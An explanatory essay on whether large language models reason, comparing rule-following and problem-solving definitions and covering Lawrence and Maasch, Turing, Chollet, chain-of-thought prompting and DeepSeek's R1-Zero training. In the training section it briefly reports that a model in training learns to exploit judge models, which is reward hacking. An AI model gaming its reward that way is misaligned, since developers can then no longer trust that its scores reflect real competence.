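# Whether large language models reason: rule-following and problem-solving definitions of reasoning

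## The question, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts well how a passage continues. The models now solve problems in mathematics and programming that people solve by reasoning. People still disagree about whether the models reason too, and better models have not settled the question, because many of those who disagree already agree about what the models can do.

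A case from 2026 shows how that is possible. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Two months later, the journalist John Pavlus asked two researchers about such models for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, said of the proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University does not contest the result, but his working hypothesis is that such models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning that they draw on the written reasoning in their training text to assemble text that resembles reasoning and may turn out to be correct. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

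Both men accept the proof, so checking it again would not help. They disagree about the process that produced it, and outsiders have only an edited summary of that process. More impressive results don't settle the matter either. When Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude that November, the critic Gary Marcus called the news amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) and compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose brute force did not carry over to much else.

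The disagreement is easier to follow with two definitions in hand.

Under the **narrow definition**, reasoning is a process in which each step applies a rule exactly to symbols or beliefs. A correct answer reached any other way is not a product of reasoning, no matter how often the method works.

On the **broad definition**, reasoning is any process that reliably produces correct answers to novel problems, however it works internally. A novel problem is one whose answer does not appear in the system's training material.

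Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, defend a version of the narrow definition but take no position on whether today's models meet it. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, comes close to the broad definition. He holds that a system succeeds at general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the domains people reason about, without relying on memorisation alone.

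Much of the technical literature doesn't choose between the rule-following and problem-solving definitions. Huang and Chang's survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), includes both "formal reasoning", which follows a set of rules, and "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) quotes these definitions and concludes that what researchers mean by the word "is not clear at all". One paper can therefore report that a model reasons and another that it does not, without the two contradicting each other.

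### One token at a time

Both definitions apply to a machine whose basic operation is simple to describe. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Each is a word or part of a word, and Rothschild puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word. The network then makes a forward pass: one run, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. If the tokens so far are x₁, …, xₜ, the pass computes

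P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

for every token in the model's vocabulary at once. After "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", a well-trained network gives most of the probability to "dog".

During the pass, the text goes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using the numbers of the tokens before it. Nobody writes rules of logic or arithmetic into the layers. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, contrast this with classical symbolic AI, in which reasoning consists of explicitly encoded formal rules and logical operators. Training might still have produced numbers that carry out such rules, but one cannot tell from the architecture alone whether it did.

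A forward pass produces probabilities, and a procedure called sampling then uses them to pick one token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 1, sampling uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to one, so three candidates at 60, 30 and 10 per cent move to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the likeliest token approaches 100 per cent. At any temperature above zero, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on another.

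The chosen token then goes onto the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This loop matters for the question of reasoning because it lets the model use written text as working memory. The network's own numbers stay fixed while it answers, and every pass goes through the same number of layers, so a model that must give its answer in the next token has only one pass to find it. If the model can write "23 − 20 = 3" first, it can take the 3 as input on the next pass and has only the rest of the problem left to do.

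### From a prompting method to reasoning models

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and its final answer. It began as a prompting method. Researchers had already tried training and prompting models with intermediate computations, called "scratchpads", according to Huang and Chang's survey. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get a model to write out intermediate steps, with no change to the model.

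In one of their illustrations, a model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a sample question with only its final answer. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote out its own working and correctly answered 9. With eight such worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models of the day more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) did not improve, and the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

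Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why the method worked, using two Google models, LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and the largest PaLM (540 billion). When asked to give the working after the answer, the models scored about the same as when asked for no working, as we would expect if the working helps by becoming input to the answer. Asking for a row of dots instead of the working did not help either, so extra passes alone were not enough in those models. These results cover only two models from 2022, and later work on the written steps complicates them.

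A model can write out intermediate steps even without worked examples in the prompt. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compare the prompting methods on the problem of how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of his 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. With a worked example in the prompt, or with just the words "Let's think step by step", the model writes that there are 8 golf balls and then that 4 are blue. With examples that contain only questions and answers, it writes only the 4.

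A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024, but published neither its training recipe nor its chains of thought (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the simplest version, R1-Zero, illustrates the principle well.

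Training R1-Zero went like this. For each question the current model wrote 16 attempts. A program then checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against test cases where the task was programming. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its working and its answer between the proper markers. DeepSeek imposed no constraint on the working itself. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

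A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the attempts with positive scores somewhat more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt equals the mean and the question doesn't change the model, so the method needs problems that the model already solves sometimes.

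Over about 10,000 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its chains of thought grew much longer and began to include passages where it checked its work or tried another approach, though nobody had trained it on examples of doing so. The released model, R1, went through further stages, including a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy but made the text easier to read.

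Wang and colleagues call this kind of reward verifiable, meaning that a simple deterministic function computes it, with no second model acting as judge. DeepSeek avoided judge models for these tasks because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit them. Two attempts with the same correct answer and the same format earn the same reward, whether or not each step follows from the one before. R1-Zero's training therefore selected for something close to reasoning in the broad sense. It selected for reasoning in the narrow sense only to the extent that exact steps are how a model gets hard problems right, which may well often be the case. The name "reasoning model" describes how developers built a model, so it doesn't settle whether the model reasons. Wang and colleagues note that nearly all these models have the same structure as the chat models before them.

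### Inference, validity and competence

The word "inference" can cause confusion here because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model, as opposed to training it. "Inference-time scaling", which Marjanović and colleagues describe, means having the model write at greater length in the hope of a better answer. Philosophers use "inference" to mean drawing a conclusion from premises. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses one account, Paul Boghossian's, on which a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. A model that completes a nursery rhyme is performing inference in the engineer's sense, whether or not it has drawn a conclusion from premises.

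Philosophers commonly sort inferences by how the premises support the conclusion. In deduction, the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion. For example, all metals conduct electricity and gold is a metal, so gold conducts electricity. In induction, we reason from observed cases to further ones. Every copper wire anyone has tested conducts electricity, so the next one will too. In abduction, we infer the hypothesis that would best explain what we have observed. If a shiny strip of unknown material bends without breaking and carries a current, it is probably metal, because that would explain all of these observations.

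Only deduction aims at logical validity. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a rule of inference is valid if and only if the conclusion is true in every interpretation in which all the premises are true. An interpretation assigns meanings to the non-logical words, so validity depends on an argument's form, not its subject. The argument about gold remains valid if "whales" replaces "gold", "mammals" replaces "metals" and "breathe air" replaces "conduct electricity". An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All metals are magnetic; gold is a metal; so gold is magnetic" is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false.

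Inferring that the strip of unknown material is metal because it conducts electricity is not logically valid, since graphite also conducts and is not a metal. But the inference may still be sensible. If the narrow definition required logical validity, it would exclude most of what scientists and doctors do. Lawrence and Maasch's version does not require it. Their rules can involve probability and approximation, as long as the process applies them exactly.

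Another distinction, from linguistics, separates the two sides. Performance is what a system scores on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. A score can overstate competence, as when a pupil has seen the exam paper in advance, or understate it, as when a pupil who knows how to add makes a slip. Language models provide odd examples of understatement. The largest models that Wei and colleagues tested more than doubled their scores when the prompt contained worked steps, although their parameters were the same. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on the AIME when each attempt counted by itself, and 86.7 per cent when the evaluators sampled many answers to each question and kept the most common one. It is hard to say which figure measures R1-Zero's competence.

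On the broad definition, this is a practical difficulty. Researchers decide which test conditions are fair, make sure the problems are novel, and count correct answers. A system is competent if it performs reliably under those conditions. For Lawrence and Maasch, no number of correct answers is enough, because reasoning is the process that produces an answer, and a system could reach the same answer by memory or guessing.

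## Reasoning as the exact application of rules

The narrow definition has a long history in logic. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle showed the form of an argument by replacing its subject matter with letters: if A belongs to every B, and B belongs to every C, then A belongs to every C.

George Boole turned such patterns into algebra in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). In a slightly modernised version of his notation, x is the class of whales, y is the class of mammals, and xy is the class of things that are both. "All whales are mammals" becomes x = xy, because picking out the mammals among the whales leaves all the whales. If z is the class of things that breathe air, "all mammals breathe air" becomes y = yz. Substitution then gives x = xy = x(yz) = (xy)z = xz, so all whales breathe air. Each step replaces or regroups letters, so someone could carry out every step without knowing what the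 letters mean.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975) built a theory of intelligence on this kind of symbol manipulation. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression is a physical arrangement of symbols, such as a row of marks. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out.

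The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon use "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They present the hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and accept that it could be false. A language model that had general intelligence without being a symbol system would refute the claim of necessity. It would not refute the narrow definition, which is a proposal about how to use the word "reasoning".

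The strength of Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopaedia article *Physical symbol system* reports an objection from David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory is a symbol, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that a digital machine can be intelligent. Newell and Simon wanted to make a stronger claim, about how an intelligent machine must be organised.

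### Systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought, at least, has to work on structured symbols. They were arguing against connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they call systematicity. We would expect this if thoughts have parts, since the same three parts in a different order make the other thought. If each thought were a single unit without parts, a mind could have one of these thoughts and be incapable of the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. Philosophers call this view the language of thought hypothesis. It holds that thinking consists of operations on the grammatical structure of these inner sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia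 of Philosophy, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*).

The argument matters for the narrow definition because rules of logic can be applied only to representations that have structure. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q. To apply it, a system has to detect that the P standing alone is the same as the P inside the conditional. It cannot do this if its representation of "if P then Q" has no part that corresponds to P.

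*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionists. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of thought, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought only describes how that language is implemented, rather than offering an alternative to it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the assumption that networks lack structured representations, pointing out that researchers had already built networks that have them. If they are right, we can't rule out rule-following in a language model just because it is a neural network. We have to look at what it learned in training, and a later section covers that evidence.

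### Lawrence and Maasch's definition

*Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) is the fullest current statement of the narrow definition. This position paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the final version of *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*. Lawrence and Maasch hold that a system can learn its rules from data and revise them later, whereas the designers of early symbolic AI expected human experts to write the rules. A rule can be a theorem, a function, a policy for choosing actions or a decision boundary.

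Their formal definition describes a system by its state at each step t:

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

Here E is evidence, meaning information from outside the system. B is the system's beliefs, meaning information it started with or produced in earlier steps. R is the set of rules it currently holds. "Belief" is a technical term, and Lawrence and Maasch do not argue that a system needs understanding or consciousness to reason.

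There are two types of rule. A local rule r takes beliefs and evidence and returns new beliefs. A meta rule m takes the rules, together with the beliefs and evidence, and returns new rules. A single step receives any new evidence and then applies one rule of each type:

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

Rₜ₊₁ = m(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁)

Something has to choose r and m from the available rules. Lawrence and Maasch call this a rule selector and treat it as part of the reasoner but not of the reasoning. Choosing a rule may involve agency, intelligence or creativity, but applying it requires only exactness. The selector can therefore be a black box, such as a neural network, without affecting whether the process is reasoning.

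On their definition, a change of state is valid if and only if it results from applying a rule in Rₜ to the contents of Sₜ. This process validity differs from the logical validity defined in the previous section, which an argument has regardless of how it was produced. Process validity depends on how the machine reached a state, so the same conclusion can be process-valid in one machine and not in another. A valid change of state is also sound if the beliefs, rules and evidence behind it are all true by some external standard.

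### A worked example

Suppose the evidence consists of four statements. The river is high. If the river is high, the bridge is shut. If the bridge is shut, the bus takes the motorway. If the bus takes the motorway, it arrives late. The system starts with no beliefs and has two local rules. One is modus ponens, which adds to the beliefs the "then" part of every conditional whose "if" part is among the beliefs or evidence. The other is the identity rule, which returns the beliefs unchanged. The only meta rule leaves the rules as they are.

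| Step | Local rule | Statements used | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | modus ponens | The river is high; if the river is high, the bridge is shut | The bridge is shut |
| 2 | modus ponens | The bridge is shut; if the bridge is shut, the bus takes the motorway | The bridge is shut; the bus takes the motorway |
| 3 | modus ponens | The bus takes the motorway; if it does, it arrives late | The bridge is shut; the bus takes the motorway; the bus arrives late |

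A stopping rule ends the process once the beliefs settle whether the bus will be late. Every belief in the last column comes from a rule the system holds, so all three steps are process-valid. If the four statements are true, the steps are also sound.

Deduction like this is a very restricted case, because no evidence arrives along the way and the rules never change. Lawrence and Maasch also apply their definition to Bayesian inference, where the rule is a formula for revising a probability. Suppose the system starts with a 20 per cent probability that the bridge is shut, and a driver then reports that it is. If drivers report a closure 90 per cent of the time when the bridge is shut and 10 per cent when it is open, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. That step is process-valid because the system applied the formula exactly, even though the conclusion is uncertain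 and 20 per cent may have been a poor estimate.

### What passes and what fails

If a coin toss determines whether the selector picks modus ponens or the identity rule at each step, the system will take six steps on average to reach the conclusion about the bus, instead of three, because about half its steps will do nothing. It still passes the test, and Lawrence and Maasch say explicitly that the process remains valid even if the selector chooses at random, works against the goal, or picks the identity rule forever.

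Defining reasoning as the exact application of rules is meant to separate reasoning from reasoning well, just as a bad chess player who makes only legal moves is still playing chess. But the definition leaves out most of what we admire in a good reasoner. The rules of a formal proof are few and easy to apply, and a mathematician's skill lies mainly in knowing which to apply next. If a language model proposes each step of a proof and a separate program carries it out exactly, the two together meet the definition, although the model only selects the steps.

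A harder case is a system with an invalid rule, such as affirming the consequent, which infers P from Q and "if P then Q". If a system has this rule in place of modus ponens, and is given the same three conditionals and the statement that the bus arrived late, it will conclude that the bus took the motorway, then that the bridge is shut, then that the river is high. These conclusions may be false, since a puncture could also have made the bus late. But each belief results from exactly applying a rule in R, so each step is process-valid, and only soundness can rule it out. Lawrence and Maasch's informal definition requires "principled belief updates", which could be read as excluding fallacies, but the only counterpart to "principled" in the formal definition is the requirement that a rule produce the update.

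They accept this consequence partly because they want the definition to cover subjects where people disagree about the right rules. Two people with conflicting moral principles can both reason validly about the same case, as long as each applies their own principles exactly.

A system that has the rule modus ponens and applies it correctly 99 times in 100 would complete our three-step argument without error about 97 per cent of the time. Lawrence and Maasch require a system to execute each rule exactly every time, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". This system therefore fails their requirement, even though the one that consistently applies a fallacy meets it. People also make mistakes in applying rules, and a later section discusses the implications.

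Requiring exact application has some merit because small error rates add up. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step will complete a 100-step chain without error only about 37 per cent of the time. But the requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because the definition allows rules that involve chance. The same system can be described as following a different rule: draw a number from 1 to 100, apply modus ponens unless the number is 100, and otherwise write something else. If we count the random number as evidence, this rule is an ordinary function, and the system applies it exactly every time. The formal definition gives no basis for choosing between describing the system as an unreliable follower of modus ponens and describing it as a perfect follower of this worse rule.

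### The triviality objection

A whole language model can be described in the same way. A forward pass is a fixed function of the text so far, and sampling is a fixed procedure once the random number is given. We can treat the prompt and the random numbers as the evidence, the tokens already written as the beliefs, and the network together with the sampling procedure as the only local rule. Every new token then results from exactly applying a rule that the system holds. On this description, every language model is always reasoning, even when it gets the answer wrong, and so is an untrained network with random weights that writes gibberish. To separate reasoners from anything else, the definition has to specify which rules count and at what level to look for them.

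Lawrence and Maasch anticipate much of this in an appendix. Their example is a simple predictor that counts how often one word follows another in a body of text. If "lazy" occurs 50 times and "dog" comes next in 30 of them, the predictor gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. It then writes the most probable word. They say this process is valid under their definition even if the resulting text is false, and they describe large language models as a more complex instance of next-token prediction. The important question, in their view, is whether the rule is sound for the purpose at hand. They likewise say that a program that answers "4" to every question meets the definition "vacuously", and they add that fitting the formal definition "is not necessarily meaningful in itself".

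They leave the researcher to specify the beliefs, evidence and rules in a particular problem and to justify that choice. Their checklist, though not the definition, also requires a useful, nontrivial process "beyond standard ML inference", which excludes the token-by-token description.

This reply is a large concession. If nearly every computation is process-valid, then process validity doesn't separate reasoning from imitation. Soundness has to do that instead, and it depends on an external standard of truth. A critic could fairly respond that we are now judging a system largely by whether it gets things right, which is close to the broad definition. The two standards still differ, since soundness applies to the rules and intermediate beliefs as well as to the final answer.

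The objection also affects the idea that gave the earlier version of the paper its title. On their project page, Lawrence and Maasch define a **reasoning zombie** as a system that superficially behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms necessary for validity. The name alludes to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience. Lawrence and Maasch regard a perfect reasoning zombie, which would behave like a reasoner in all circumstances, as purely theoretical, but they argue that imperfect ones already exist. In their conference talk, they use the term "superficial emulation" instead.

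If applying any exact rule counts as reasoning, it is hard to say what a zombie lacks. Imagine a machine with an enormous table that lists a good answer to every question anyone could ask. The machine seems to be a perfect zombie, yet it exactly applies the rule "find the question in the table and print the answer beside it". To call it a zombie, we have to mean that it lacks rules of a particular kind.

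A natural repair is to require that the rules operate on statements about the problem. In the bus example, the beliefs would have to be statements about the river, the bridge and the bus, and the rule would have to take the system from some of these statements to others. A language model's tokens would be the medium that stores the statements, much as ink is the medium of a written proof. The model might produce "the bridge is shut" by applying modus ponens, or by association, because high rivers and shut bridges often occur together in its training text. Both processes apply exact rules to tokens, but only the first also applies a rule to statements.

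This version of the narrow definition has testable consequences. Modus ponens doesn't depend on what P and Q are about, so a system that applies it exactly will do as well with "if the wug is blick, the dax is fep" as with familiar words. A system that relies on association should do worse, because the nonsense words have no associations. A clear drop in performance would count against the claim that a system follows the rule exactly, though success with nonsense words wouldn't prove it.

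Another, stricter definition requires a system to combine rules that it learned separately. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" Most people and most recent language models can answer this without having read any text that addresses it. Presumably they combine facts they learned separately, such as when Aristotle lived and when coffee machines appeared. The paper describes a system called Robust Logic that does this explicitly. At each step, the system uses a rule learned from earlier situations to update a temporary picture of the current one. The chain of steps is mathematically sound if the rules still hold for the kinds of situation that the updates produce. The table of answers would not meet this requirement, because it has no separate rules to combine.

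Philosophers can also require that reasoning involve real beliefs. *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023) considers someone moving the beads of an abacus. The beads may represent numbers, and moving them may be an arithmetical operation, but this is not an inference over mathematical beliefs, because beads are not mental states. Requiring beliefs would exclude the abacus and the table of answers. It would also make whether language models reason depend on whether they have mental states, a question that Lawrence and Maasch's technical use of "belief" was meant to avoid.

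### Scaling and accuracy

Lawrence and Maasch reply to the common objections that a rule-based approach will not work and that nobody needs it. People who make the first objection often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built into them. These critics say that symbolic AI was among the losers and that scaling up neural networks is all we need.

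Lawrence and Maasch answer that their definition requires rules but does not require people to supply them, so it is compatible with Sutton's lesson. They also deny that symbolic AI failed, citing Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and AlphaProof, a system that combines neural and symbolic methods to solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They call it speculation that scale will be enough. They note that scaling has not yet stopped models from making things up, and they cite a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

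The point about learned rules seems right, and it answers the appeal to Sutton. The survey is weaker support because it was about general intelligence, not reasoning, and it predates the mathematical results of 2026. In any case, a supporter of the narrow definition can accept that scaling may succeed, since larger networks might learn to apply rules exactly and would then reason in the narrow sense.

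The other objection is that if a system's answers are consistently right, it hardly matters how it gets them. Lawrence and Maasch reply, "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". For some purposes a zombie is good enough. But a test covers a limited number of cases, and a system that does well on it may still fail when conditions change, something rare happens, or an adversary looks for weaknesses. In their talk they quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They consider such failures especially serious in medicine and policing.

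They go further and say that any field that requires correct results will require guarantees of validity, because validity is a precondition of soundness. That doesn't follow, because a correct answer doesn't require soundness, even though soundness includes validity by their definition. A system can reach a true conclusion by a lucky guess or by association, and someone else can check it afterwards. Validity alone doesn't guarantee correctness either, as the system that affirms the consequent shows.

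Applying a good rule exactly provides a guarantee. For example, if a system applies modus ponens exactly to true premises, its conclusions are true in every case, including those nobody tested. No score on a finite test can establish this. To get the same guarantee for a trained network, someone would first have to find the rule among its billions of numbers and show that the network never departs from it. Alternatively, a program such as Lean, whose rules people wrote and can inspect, can check each step.

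## Reasoning as correct answers to new problems

On the broad definition, only a machine's answers count, so nobody has to look for rules inside it. The mathematician Alan Turing made the classic case for judging machines this way in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

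Turing's main argument was that we already judge each other by behaviour. We could be certain that another person thinks only by being that person, so in practice we assume that everyone does. Examiners also play a version of the imitation game when they question a student aloud to find out whether he understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined asking the author of a sonnet about a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well, which it wouldn't, because it doesn't scan. A recording of someone reading the sonnet could not answer that, because whoever made it did not know the question was coming.

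Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the imitation game for that reason, so he was not using the game to define thought. He claimed only that if a machine played well, we would not need to worry about that possibility.

The weakness of Turing's game is that the interrogator can be fooled. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the science writer Philip Ball reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper largely agreed that the test had always been meaningless. He blames our readiness to see minds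 in mindless things. The broad definition avoids this problem because it requires correct answers, which an examiner can check, rather than convincing ones.

### Two recent defences

Rothschild uses "reason" in what he calls a mechanical sense. He asks whether a system produces reasonable inferences, and treats whether it has beliefs or intentions as a separate question. For example, he asked ChatGPT in 2024 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the table would tilt and the roll would move towards the short leg and perhaps fall off. That is a decent answer, although a roll standing on its end, rather than lying on its side, would probably stay put.

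One objection is that a language model has mastered only language. Rothschild replies by imagining a fluent idiot, a program that writes good English and stays roughly on topic but makes no sense. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it says that birds build nests in many states. Language models do much better than this, so they must have more than a command of English.

Another objection is that the models repeat text from their training data. Rothschild answers that there isn't enough text in the world for most exchanges to already appear in it. He adds that even a model that only repeated passages would have to solve a hard inference problem to choose the right one. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because a search engine also chooses passages, and few people would say it reasons about their contents.

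Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". They describe it as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. Reasoning models write out steps like a person thinking aloud, build on those steps, and sometimes correct their own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie call this simulated reasoning and count it as a subset of what people do when they reason. They point out that people also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and often use shortcuts without understanding the principles behind them.

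They concede that simulated reasoning is "brittle and not very reliable". It lacks common sense and contact with the world, so a model can confuse two cases that are worded alike but have different causes. Unusual or adversarial inputs easily lead to errors, and one wrong step can make all the later steps wrong.

That makes it harder to use their argument to show that models meet the broad definition, which requires reliability. The natural response is to define reliability relative to a range of problems. A model might then reason about school algebra but not about kitchen accidents, and we would have to test each kind of problem separately.

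### What counts as a novel problem

Turing also considered the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new". He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught, or come from following well-known principles. The reply works because newness comes in degrees. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems for testing language models, uses Margaret Boden's classification of creativity to distinguish three kinds of generalisation, which correspond roughly to the first three rows below. The letter-counting problem and the pairing of divisors with roots come from *OMEGA*.

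| What is new | What the system has already seen | The novel problem |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | How many distinct five-letter strings can you make from three c's, two a's and two t's? (130) | The same question for four c's, two a's and one t (70) |
| The combination of steps | How to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, and how to find the roots of one polynomial | Which roots do x² − 5x + 6 and x² − 7x + 10 share? (The common divisor is x − 2, so the answer is 2) |
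| The method | How to count strings by listing the cases | How many five-letter strings contain a repeated letter? (Count all the strings and subtract those without repeats: 3,987,776) |
| The answer itself | Published mathematics | A conjecture that mathematicians have tried and failed to settle, such as Erdős's about distances in the plane |

A new method is the hardest of these to verify. Textbooks often teach the trick of subtracting from the total, so the string problem tests for a new method only if the system wasn't trained on that trick. Researchers can ensure this by training a small model from scratch, but outsiders can seldom confirm it for a commercial model trained on a large share of all public text.

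It is much easier to show that an answer is new, but a new answer can come from known methods. Almost certainly nobody has ever multiplied two given random 50-digit numbers, yet anyone who knows long multiplication can find the product. An open conjecture is a better test because capable people have already tried the obvious methods. Even so, a combination of known steps that nobody had thought of trying may settle it.

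If new numbers are enough to make a multiplication problem novel, then a pocket calculator reasons under the broad definition. A defender of this definition who rejects that result has to require more novelty or a wider range of problems.

### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet (2019) asks for both, and also considers whose experience counts. A situation may be new to a program but not to the engineer who wrote it, in which case the engineer may have done the hard part. His stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires the situation to be new to both the program and the engineer.

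By this standard, a program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possibility does not generalise at all, because nothing it meets is uncertain. Chollet says the same of a sorting algorithm proved correct. This puts the algorithm at the bottom of his scale, although it is a model example of reasoning in the narrow sense. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unfamiliar photographs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met.

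Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge built into it), its practice, and how much the tasks differ from what it has already encountered. If two systems start with similar priors and get the same practice at tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

He controls for priors and experience because developers can otherwise raise a program's skill through either, by writing the solution into the program or by supplying more data. His example is a table that stores past situations with good responses and answers each new situation with the response to the most similar one. With enough data, such a table could master any video game, but it would never get better at generalising. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the game Dota 2, had the equivalent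 of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably.

This is why Chollet warns against confusing the process of intelligence with its products. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can safely infer that a person who plays well has a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because its engineers did the learning. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof.

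Chollet's formal model separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, and the test measures how well the skill program performs. When a neural network learns a game, the training algorithm is part of the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. A language model whose weights no longer change seems to be a skill program too, although it can also acquire skills itself, by picking up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt. Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each have a hidden rule of their own, to test for this ability.

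Chollet's measure of intelligence, which is based on efficient learning, does not transfer directly to reasoning. Someone who took ten years to learn how to prove theorems may still reason well about the next one. Even for intelligence, the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation but doubts that it is the whole. Chollet's measure is more useful for judging evidence, because it gives a reason to discount a high score when the developers knew the task in advance or could supply unlimited practice.

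### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test but, he argued, would have no intelligence. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B, C.

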